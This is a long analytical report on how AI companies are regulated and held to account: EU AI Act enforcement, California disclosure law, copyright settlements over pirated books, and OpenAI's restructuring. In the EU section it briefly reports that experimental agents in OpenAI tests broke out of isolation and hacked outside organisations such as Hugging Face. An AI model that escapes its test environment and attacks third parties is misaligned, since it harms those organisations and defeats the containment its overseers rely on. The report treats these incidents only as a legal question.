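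The Commission probably sent the requests on 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who was well placed to know because his firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq probably gave the later date because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, publicly confirmed the requests that day, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

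A more important disagreement is over whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, the Act distinguishes between "simple" requests, which a company may decline, and requests by formal decision. Mondaq points out that this distinction belongs to Article 75, which covers AI systems. The title did not make the requests voluntary, because Article 91, which covers models, has no optional version and under it the provider "shall supply the information requested".

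Companies that ignore a request can also be fined. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent of turnover for this, but the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the full 3 per cent maximum.

The second set of requests gives some evidence of companies' attitudes to the law, because the duties had applied for a year without the Commission having the power to impose fines. A company that looked only at penalties had little reason to publish a training summary during that year, but one that accepted the rule would have published it anyway. More than 30 companies had not published one. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory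 summary.

Some of the missing summaries may not have been due yet, because the Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The 30 companies are also unnamed and may include few frontier developers. The Commission, by contrast, says most providers of the most advanced models signed and implemented the Code during that same year. OpenAI and Google said in August that they would keep cooperating with the Commission and comply with the law, according to *ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google* (2026).

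Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and had not announced any breach. Three days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. An investigation in this sense can consist of requests and meetings, and does not mean that the Commission has opened proceedings to impose a fine. The public record up to early December shows no such proceedings and no fine under these rules.

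After four months, it is too early to call that leniency. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Does the Act cover an unreleased model?

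Euronews also reported a dispute over whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

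Huxiu's legal commentary sets out the case that the Act does not cover a prototype that stays inside the company. The duties fall on "providers", which are companies that place a model on the market by supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Combined with the exclusion for research, these definitions suggest that an internal prototype triggers none of the duties, however capable it is. The commentary describes this as a structural gap and attributes it to legislators having had finished products in mind.

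Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues instead that companies cannot assume a model is outside the Act because they keep it in-house. Several parts of the law support this view. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so at least one duty begins before release. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation but are not binding, limit the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development and prototyping. A company would have trouble showing that an unreleased model fits that description if it also uses the model for its everyday work.

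The implementing regulation also supports Andrš's reading. If the Commission can block a release because of an apparent breach, a breach must be possible before release. However, the Commission wrote that regulation and cannot use it to widen a law that the European Parliament and the member states adopted. The apparent breach might also concern duties that apply at the moment of release, such as publishing the training summary. Press reports in August, such as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), stated without qualification that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is true only if Andrš's reading is at least partly right.

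The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real world conditions", which it defines as something a developer does on purpose, outside the laboratory, to gather data. The agents' attacks on real companies are another possible argument for coverage, but that argument is weakened because OpenAI meant its test to run in isolation.

The wording favours OpenAI on the prototype alone, because measuring how well a new model can hack is research on any ordinary reading. Its position is weaker on the breach as a whole. OpenAI did release the other model involved, and the exclusion does not obviously protect a released model just because it is running in a test. OpenAI's public models also make it a provider, so the AI Office can ask how it contains and monitors its agents, as long as the answers help to assess those models. The office may therefore never need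 to settle the prototype's status.

OpenAI could also object that a fine for the breach itself would be retroactive punishment, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts. The agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August. However, the duties already applied at the time of the attack, and the implementing regulation does not expressly bar fines for earlier conduct. The Commission would avoid the objection if it found a failure that continued after 2 August.

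The same breach could fall outside both California's law and the EU's, for different reasons. SB 53's reporting duty applies whether or not a model has been released, but Cal OES found that the breach fell below the law's threshold. The EU defines an incident more broadly, but its rules may not cover the model.

### Access to Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber

In spring 2026, before its powers took effect, the Commission tried to get access to two models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI approached it and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic was slower to agree, though Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested its model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, and Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not speculate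 on whether access would follow. Regnier avoided saying whether the Commission had asked for access, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had refused anything.

Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Neither company was under an order to open its model at the time. OpenAI's offer shows a willingness to cooperate, but it also brought favourable publicity and required little of the company. Anthropic's caution could reflect doubts about security, since a stolen copy of Mythos would be dangerous. When journalists asked the Commission how it would protect a model in its care, Regnier gave no specifics.

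Virkkunen said that from August companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. This strengthens the Commission's bargaining position, but the Commission still depends on companies' cooperation. A company that refuses access risks a fine, but the AI Office cannot test a model the company will not hand over. Mondaq describes powers to interview people and inspect premises only for AI systems, not for models. If OpenAI or Anthropic left something out of an answer, the Commission might learn of it only from a whistleblower, another government or the press. The AI Office launched a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers before its new powers took effect.

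Staffing also limits enforcement. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, and Christoph adds that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models. When the Commission checks an expert's independence, the implementing regulation requires it to consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. There is good reason for this rule, but it makes evaluators harder to find because many of the people who know these models best have worked for the companies that make them.

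### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Commission has since brought ChatGPT under a second law, the Digital Services Act, by classifying it as a "very large online search engine" after it passed the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*). OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional duties, which include removing illegal content and protecting the privacy and security of minors. Its spokesperson said the company was preparing to comply.

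Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide revenue, twice the AI Act's ceiling. In July it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million, and it was already investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot, under the same law. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year, which SB 53 does not.

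The designation avoids the dispute over unreleased models because ChatGPT is clearly on the market. It covers the service's effects on users in Europe, such as the kind of harm to teenagers that American states allege in their lawsuits. It does little about the breaches of 2026, in which experimental models broke into other companies' servers during tests.

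## Pirated books and undisclosed training data

By early December 2026, no fine under SB 53 or the EU AI Act was publicly known, but Anthropic had committed to paying $1.5 billion in a copyright case. Two features of American copyright law help explain the difference. Copyright owners can sue without waiting for an attorney general or a regulator to act. If they registered a work in time, they can also claim statutory damages without proving that they lost money. A court chooses the amount per work, within limits set by statute.

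### What Anthropic copied

The case behind the payment, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, began in August 2024, when the novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued the company in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Soon after Anthropic's founding in January 2021, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In July 2022 the company took at least two million from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi).

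Anthropic had concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. Alsup found that the company could have bought the books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but the company kept the files.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company then spent many millions of dollars on print books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It started buying books before Bartz sued it, but after authors had sued OpenAI and Meta. Legal risk seems to have changed how Anthropic acquired new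 books, but the company still kept the pirated copies it already had.

### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic relied on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Alsup weighed these factors separately for three kinds of copying:

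- **Training on books** was fair use. Alsup called it "quintessentially transformative", because the models learned from books in order to produce new text, as a human writer might. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work. If it had, he wrote, they would have a different case.
- **Scanning bought books** was also fair use. Each digital file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for, and nothing showed that anyone outside the company received it.
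- **Keeping a library of pirated books** was not fair use. Anthropic kept the files even after deciding not to train on them, and buying copies later did not undo the infringement.

Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it immediately used the file for training and then deleted it. He did not have to decide that point.

Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only to train models, and that the pirated library was therefore as lawful as the training. But it resisted telling the court which files it had trained on. It handed over a spreadsheet showing what its training sets contained, then took it back, and Judge Alsup held the missing evidence against the company. Anthropic answered the court's questions poorly, although litigants may sometimes take back a document they disclosed by mistake, and the dispute over the spreadsheet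 was still pending.

### Why Anthropic settled

The ruling left the claims over the pirated library for trial. In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, allowing the three authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books Anthropic had taken from LibGen or PiLiMi. Anthropic objected that damages could reach $150,000 per work, but Alsup rejected that argument, according to the law firm McKool Smith. Anthropic also argued that some downloads contained only parts of books, but it could not produce an example from LibGen, according to Mondaq.

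The two sides agreed terms that August. The final list contained 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Multiplying that number by the possible awards gives the range of outcomes that Anthropic faced if it lost:

| Payment per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
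| About $3,100, the settlement before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the maximum without wilful infringement | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

Alsup noted that $750 per work is the most common award in copyright cases. At that rate, losing at trial would have cost Anthropic about a quarter of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay. But a jury that read the messages about avoiding legal trouble might have found the infringement wilful. If the chance of the highest award was just over 2 per cent, the expected loss was more than the settlement. For an award of $30,000 per work, the chance had to be about 10 per cent.

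Even a middling award could have ruined Anthropic, whose annual revenue Alsup's order put at over $1 billion. The authors also had reasons to settle, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class certification, and judges have questioned whether very large statutory awards to a class violate due process.

Copyright damages grow with the number of works, so a company that takes twice as many registered books doubles what it could owe. The class lawyers also had a financial reason to pursue the case, since a win would pay their fees. A small fixed fine does not create this kind of pressure. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while the settlement was $1.5 billion.

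The deterrent has weaknesses, however. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, but the class covered fewer than half a million works. Some of the other copies were duplicates, and many books had not been registered in time to qualify for statutory damages. Anthropic also paid years after it had benefited from the books. In November 2026 it raised about $93.5 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores* (2026). The maximum award would have destroyed the company in 2025, but a year later it could have paid that award from this one share sale. In hindsight, pirating the books and paying for them later may have been a good bargain, though Anthropic could not have known that when it took the risk.

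### Payments, appeals and new suits

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that she cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million from the $187.5 million they requested. Under the default terms, publishers and authors split the money for a book equally if the publishing contract is still in force. The novelist Courtney Milan reported receiving a first payment of about 70 per cent in November. The rest will follow Anthropic's last instalment, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

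Some appeals concern only fees. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* describes a challenge by two law firms that the judge excluded from the award. A class member also appealed the settlement itself, partly because it leaves out unregistered books. The first payments went ahead despite these appeals.

Anthropic promised to destroy the pirated files, and in return the class gave up its claims over past copying for training. The class kept any claims about Claude's outputs and about copying from 25 August 2025 onwards, so the settlement did not license future copying. Anthropic also stated that the training data for its commercially released models included no part of LibGen or PiLiMi. Alsup had found that Anthropic used portions of both to train models. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially.

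Owners of 1,802 works left the class so they could sue separately. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, those works alone could bring awards of about $270 million. One group, including the writers Tobias Wolff and Chang-rae Lee, sued in May 2026, seeking the maximum and an order against training on their books, according to Infobae's *Escritores de Stanford demandaron a Anthropic por usar sus libros pirateados* (2026). No court has ruled on their claims.

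NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists further suits by music publishers and Canadian news organisations, all of which Anthropic disputes. The music publishers object to Claude's outputs as well as its training, and claims about outputs are the kind that Alsup set aside. In September 2026 a court narrowed a suit by Reddit to contract and competition claims, which could make a website's terms of use a separate limit on collecting data.

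### Meta's use of LibGen

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over the books Meta used to train its Llama models. Documents unsealed in the case show Meta's staff discussing LibGen in 2023. One engineer wrote that downloading pirated files on a company laptop did not feel right. He later warned that the file-sharing method would also upload the books to other people, which might not be legal.

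Meta had considered paying publishers for licences. According to an internal memo, the AI team had approval to use LibGen after staff escalated the question to "MZ", meaning the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg said in his deposition that he had not really heard of LibGen. Staff also proposed not disclosing the use of LibGen and worried that press coverage would weaken Meta's position with regulators.

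Meta claimed fair use. It argued that it had used the books to train Llama to write new text, that Llama could not reproduce any meaningful part of them, and that their sales had not been harmed. Chhabria ruled for Meta on training, but only on the evidence these authors had presented. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had dismissed this worry by comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

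The judges also differed on the downloading. Chhabria considered it in light of the training that followed, while Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use. Chhabria did not resolve the claim that Meta had illegally distributed books by uploading parts of them while downloading.

### Unsettled law and staff who had doubts

Nobody knew in 2021 or 2023 whether training on copyrighted books required permission, and the two judges' disagreement shows that the question was hard. A company that trained on books because its lawyers believed this was fair use had a defensible view of the law. Training on that basis does not show contempt for the law, though critics can call it unfair to authors.

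Taking the books from pirate sites is harder to defend, because staff at both Meta and Anthropic had legal doubts at the time. Those doubts do not prove that the downloading was unlawful, and Judge Chhabria was more sympathetic to Meta than its own engineer had been. Judge Alsup based his decision on what Anthropic did with the files, and said its bad faith would matter only in deciding whether the infringement was wilful.

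The doubts are better evidence of how the companies regarded the law. A company confident of its rights can state its position openly and let a copyright owner test it in court. Meta's staff proposed not disclosing the source, and Anthropic defended its library in court only because authors sued. Both companies made serious legal arguments, and Anthropic won on two of its three kinds of copying. But they acted first and argued only when sued, which looks more like hoping nobody would ask than contesting a rule.

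### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system available to Californians, even if no one has sued them. The law covers systems released since January 2022 and has no minimum company size (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data.

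OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have published disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure divides its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data (generated by AI systems). xAI's disclosure also uses broad categories. An author cannot learn from these categories whether a company used a particular book, and the law does not expressly require companies to list the works they used.

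*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between a law's aims and the disclosures it demands a "specification gap". The paper also explains that outsiders can seldom check a summary by questioning the model, because a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it, and the same passage may have come from several sources.

xAI has asked the federal courts to block the law. It argues that California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement. He reasoned that the summaries probably count as commercial speech, which states can regulate more freely, because they help customers choose between models, as The Volokh Conspiracy's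 *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports.

The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown what made its own datasets distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. That comparison is limited, because a company with an unusual data source could lose more by naming it. xAI says that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect.

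*What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) compares the training data summary required by California's AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and points out that food manufacturers resisted nutrition labels for decades. California's difficulty is that the law does not specify how detailed the summary must be. When the appeals court heard the case on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the requirement remains in force.

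xAI has published a summary while challenging the law, which counts in its favour as evidence that it treats the duty as binding. How much it counts depends on whether so general a summary satisfies the statute, and no court has decided that.

### When disclosure invites a lawsuit

Trade secrets are not the only reason to say little. A developer that names a pirate library as a source gives every author in it grounds to sue. AB 2013 has no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on the Unfair Competition Law and its maximum of $2,500 per violation. A company that only predicts penalties would compare the two risks, and would publish an honest summary only if

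*p* × *F* > *d* × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that the state punishes a missing or evasive summary, *F* is the penalty, *L* is the cost of losing a copyright case, and *d* is how much disclosure raises the chance of losing one. Suppose a developer faces a claim the size of Anthropic's settlement, and honest disclosure raises its chance of losing by one percentage point. Disclosure then costs the developer $15 million on average, which equals the penalties for 6,000 violations at $2,500 each. If a court counted one violation for each day without a proper summary, the penalties would take more than 16 years to reach that sum. Breaking the disclosure law would therefore be cheaper even if the state were certain to enforce it.

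This argument explains an incentive but does not show that any company has acted on it. That incentive might explain why some of the training summaries are missing in the EU, but so might the cost of preparing them.

A company that doesn't disclose its training data faces risks that the formula leaves out. A judge can order it to publish a summary, and a false summary could count as a deceptive practice. Deliberate concealment could also help authors prove wilful infringement, which raises the maximum award from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. What the company hides may become public anyway, since authors obtained internal messages from Anthropic and Meta through litigation, without relying on AB 2013.

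A company can usually avoid both admitting that it used pirated books and openly breaking the disclosure law. It can describe its training data as "publicly available", which is true of a pirate library that anyone can download. That phrase probably does not identify a dataset's "sources or owners", as California's AB 2013 requires, so the state could challenge it, but it gives authors very little they can use against the company.

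More detailed disclosure would help authors but give companies more reason to resist it. Shen and colleagues describe a form of access that lets someone submit a book and learn whether it is in the training data. Each match could bring the developer another claim. Companies would have less to fear if the state instead required them to name their sources to a regulator in confidence, but authors would then depend on the regulator to act.

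## OpenAI's restructuring and its agreement with two attorneys general

A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous or too loosely defined to sue when directors misuse its assets, so American states give that task to their attorneys general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A California statute gives that state's attorney general a similar role, which extends to charities from other states that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both officials before it could restructure.

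### How a charity came to control an AI company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, and profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to the investors.

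The board tried to use that control on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They plainly had the authority, but nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees also stood to lose money, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by a law firm, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

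The episode suggests that a board can hold full legal power over a company and still be unable to use it if the staff and the main investor can move the business elsewhere. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the directors gave Microsoft almost no warning and never explained their reasons in detail. A better-prepared board might have kept more support. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also a drastic step, and delaying a product by a few weeks would probably not provoke the same revolt.

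### What changed in October 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing the plan that October. By January 2025 her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The two officials had leverage because part of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank depended on a restructuring. OpenAI dropped the plan and proposed a restructuring that left the nonprofit in control.

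The attorneys general allowed the revised plan to go ahead on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. According to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), the foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received 27 per cent.

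The foundation's control does not depend on that 26 per cent. It holds a special class of share, Class N, which alone carries the right to appoint the company's directors. At some other AI companies a founder holds this kind of power personally. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the effect on the foundation was as follows:

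- 26% × ($852 billion − $122 billion) ÷ $852 billion = about 22.3%
- 22.3% × $852 billion = about $190 billion

The foundation's share of the company fell, the value of its stake rose, and its right to appoint directors stayed the same.

### The terms

The agreement with California is a signed contract of six pages, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware instead issued a Statement of No Objection after OpenAI had made a similar set of commitments. These are the terms that matter most for control and safety:

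- Appointments. The foundation has the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The word "sole" does not apply to removal, so the text leaves open whether other shareholders may remove a director too.
- Approvals. The company needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that can elect directors.
- Safety decisions. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may weigh nothing but the mission, so they must disregard shareholders' financial interests. In an ordinary public benefit corporation they would have to balance the two.
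- The Safety and Security Committee. This committee of the foundation's board reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A separate contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend the company's board meetings.
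- Notice. The foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense.
- Information. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee twice a year.

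The California agreement gives the attorney general time to react to a change of control but no veto over it. He would have to persuade a judge to stop the change within the 21 days or try to undo it later. The agreement also doesn't require OpenAI to report a safety incident when it happens. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" in connection with the scheduled meetings, so an incident could go unmentioned for up to three months.

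### What a court could enforce

Either party to the California agreement can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines. The natural remedy is a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised, and some terms suit such an order much better than others.

| Term | Evidence of a breach | What a judge could do |
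|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change of control | The foundation consented without giving notice | Suspend the transaction until the state has reviewed it |
| Annual public report | No report appeared | Order publication, though not candour |
| Staff and resources for the foundation | The company refused a reasonable request | Order the company to supply them; the foundation's board decides what it needs |
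| Safety committee's approval right | The company acted without approval | Order the company to follow its contract with the foundation |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Minutes or testimony about what directors weighed | Find that the directors broke the company's charter |
| Continued measures to reduce risks to teenagers | Very little, since almost any measure would count | Very little |

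The rule on safety decisions is the most ambitious term and one of the hardest to enforce. California's agreement requires the company's charter to contain the rule, and the charter does. Directors who ignore it breach the charter, which is a matter for Delaware's courts. An investigator would have to find out what the directors had in mind. Directors who wanted to release a model early could also argue that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful competitors to fulfil its mission. That argument refers only to the mission, but it leads to the same decision as a concern for profit.

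The attorney general has a stronger remedy if OpenAI misled him. He agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI did leave out a material fact, he could challenge the restructuring under charity law. But a judge would be reluctant to undo it completely after investors had put $122 billion into the new company. An order to give the foundation more shares or more independent directors seems more likely.

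Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement, because it covers only its parties. On OpenAI's side, the party is the foundation rather than the company, so an order would be directed at the foundation, which would then have to use its power over the company.

### Objections to the deal

A coalition of California nonprofits, unions and foundations had asked Bonta in April 2025 to intervene, in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had let charitable assets be diverted for private profit. They wanted the state to determine the assets' full market value, which they put at over $300 billion, and make OpenAI transfer that amount to independent charities. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

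What the nonprofit gave up is hard to value. Under the old structure, it was entitled to everything above the investors' caps. That right would have been worth nothing if OpenAI stayed moderately profitable, and perhaps far more than a 26 per cent stake if OpenAI came to dominate the economy. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction, and California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's announcement includes a valuation, so outsiders can't check the result.

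Critics also doubt that the foundation will use its control. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board, so they are on both sides when the company needs the foundation's consent. Every member of the safety committee except Kolter is therefore also a director of the company the committee oversees.

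Shared directors are normal when one company owns another, and they can help the owner see what its subsidiary is doing. They are a problem at OpenAI because the company also has outside investors, whose interests can conflict with the mission. To address this, the agreement provides for annual training for shared directors on their separate duties, and a majority of independent directors on the company's board. But that board decides who counts as independent. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, who joined in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

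A public share offering could add to the pressure. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Selling ordinary shares would not affect the Class N rights, and the company could not create rival voting shares without the foundation's consent. But the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, and a falling share price might make that, or a hurried release, more tempting. On the other hand, a listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue OpenAI for neglecting its purpose as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, they must together own 2 per cent of an unlisted company to sue, which is about $17 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

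Both attorneys general have defended the result. Bonta said he had secured concessions ensuring "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings said the commitments reinforced the guardrails on the technology, and that both officials had a continuing duty to hold OpenAI accountable. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission.

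### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024 to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He alleged that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to pay OpenAI's own nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026).

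The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. After three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue from the alleged breach, or from when he should have known of it, so events before 2021 were too old. OpenAI argued that this period began by 2019, when it set up the for-profit business. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the caps on profit, according to the Daily Journal. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Musk dismissed the result as a technicality about dates and promised to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

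Musk faced other difficulties besides missing the deadline. Someone who gives money to a charity without conditions normally keeps no right to control how the charity uses it, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts were unconditional. He also ran a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI argued that his attempts to hire its staff for a rival business should bar his claim, though the jury did not reach that defence either, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. An attorney general has none of these problems. California's attorney general does not have to base a claim on a gift and generally has ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. The verdict does not bind him, since he was not a party.

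The trial did produce sworn evidence about how the foundation works. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers, though he did not publicly give the reasons for each delay. It also fits the idea that a board can delay a release more easily than it can dismiss Altman. Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the foundation's role.

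Some of the nonprofits that had petitioned Bonta saw grounds to reopen the deal. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) cites text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which the coalition thought raised doubts about the board's independence. One coalition member suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. If that were proved, his promise not to object would no longer hold. The coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation before any share offering, but he is not publicly known to have done so.

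### The agreement after the breaches

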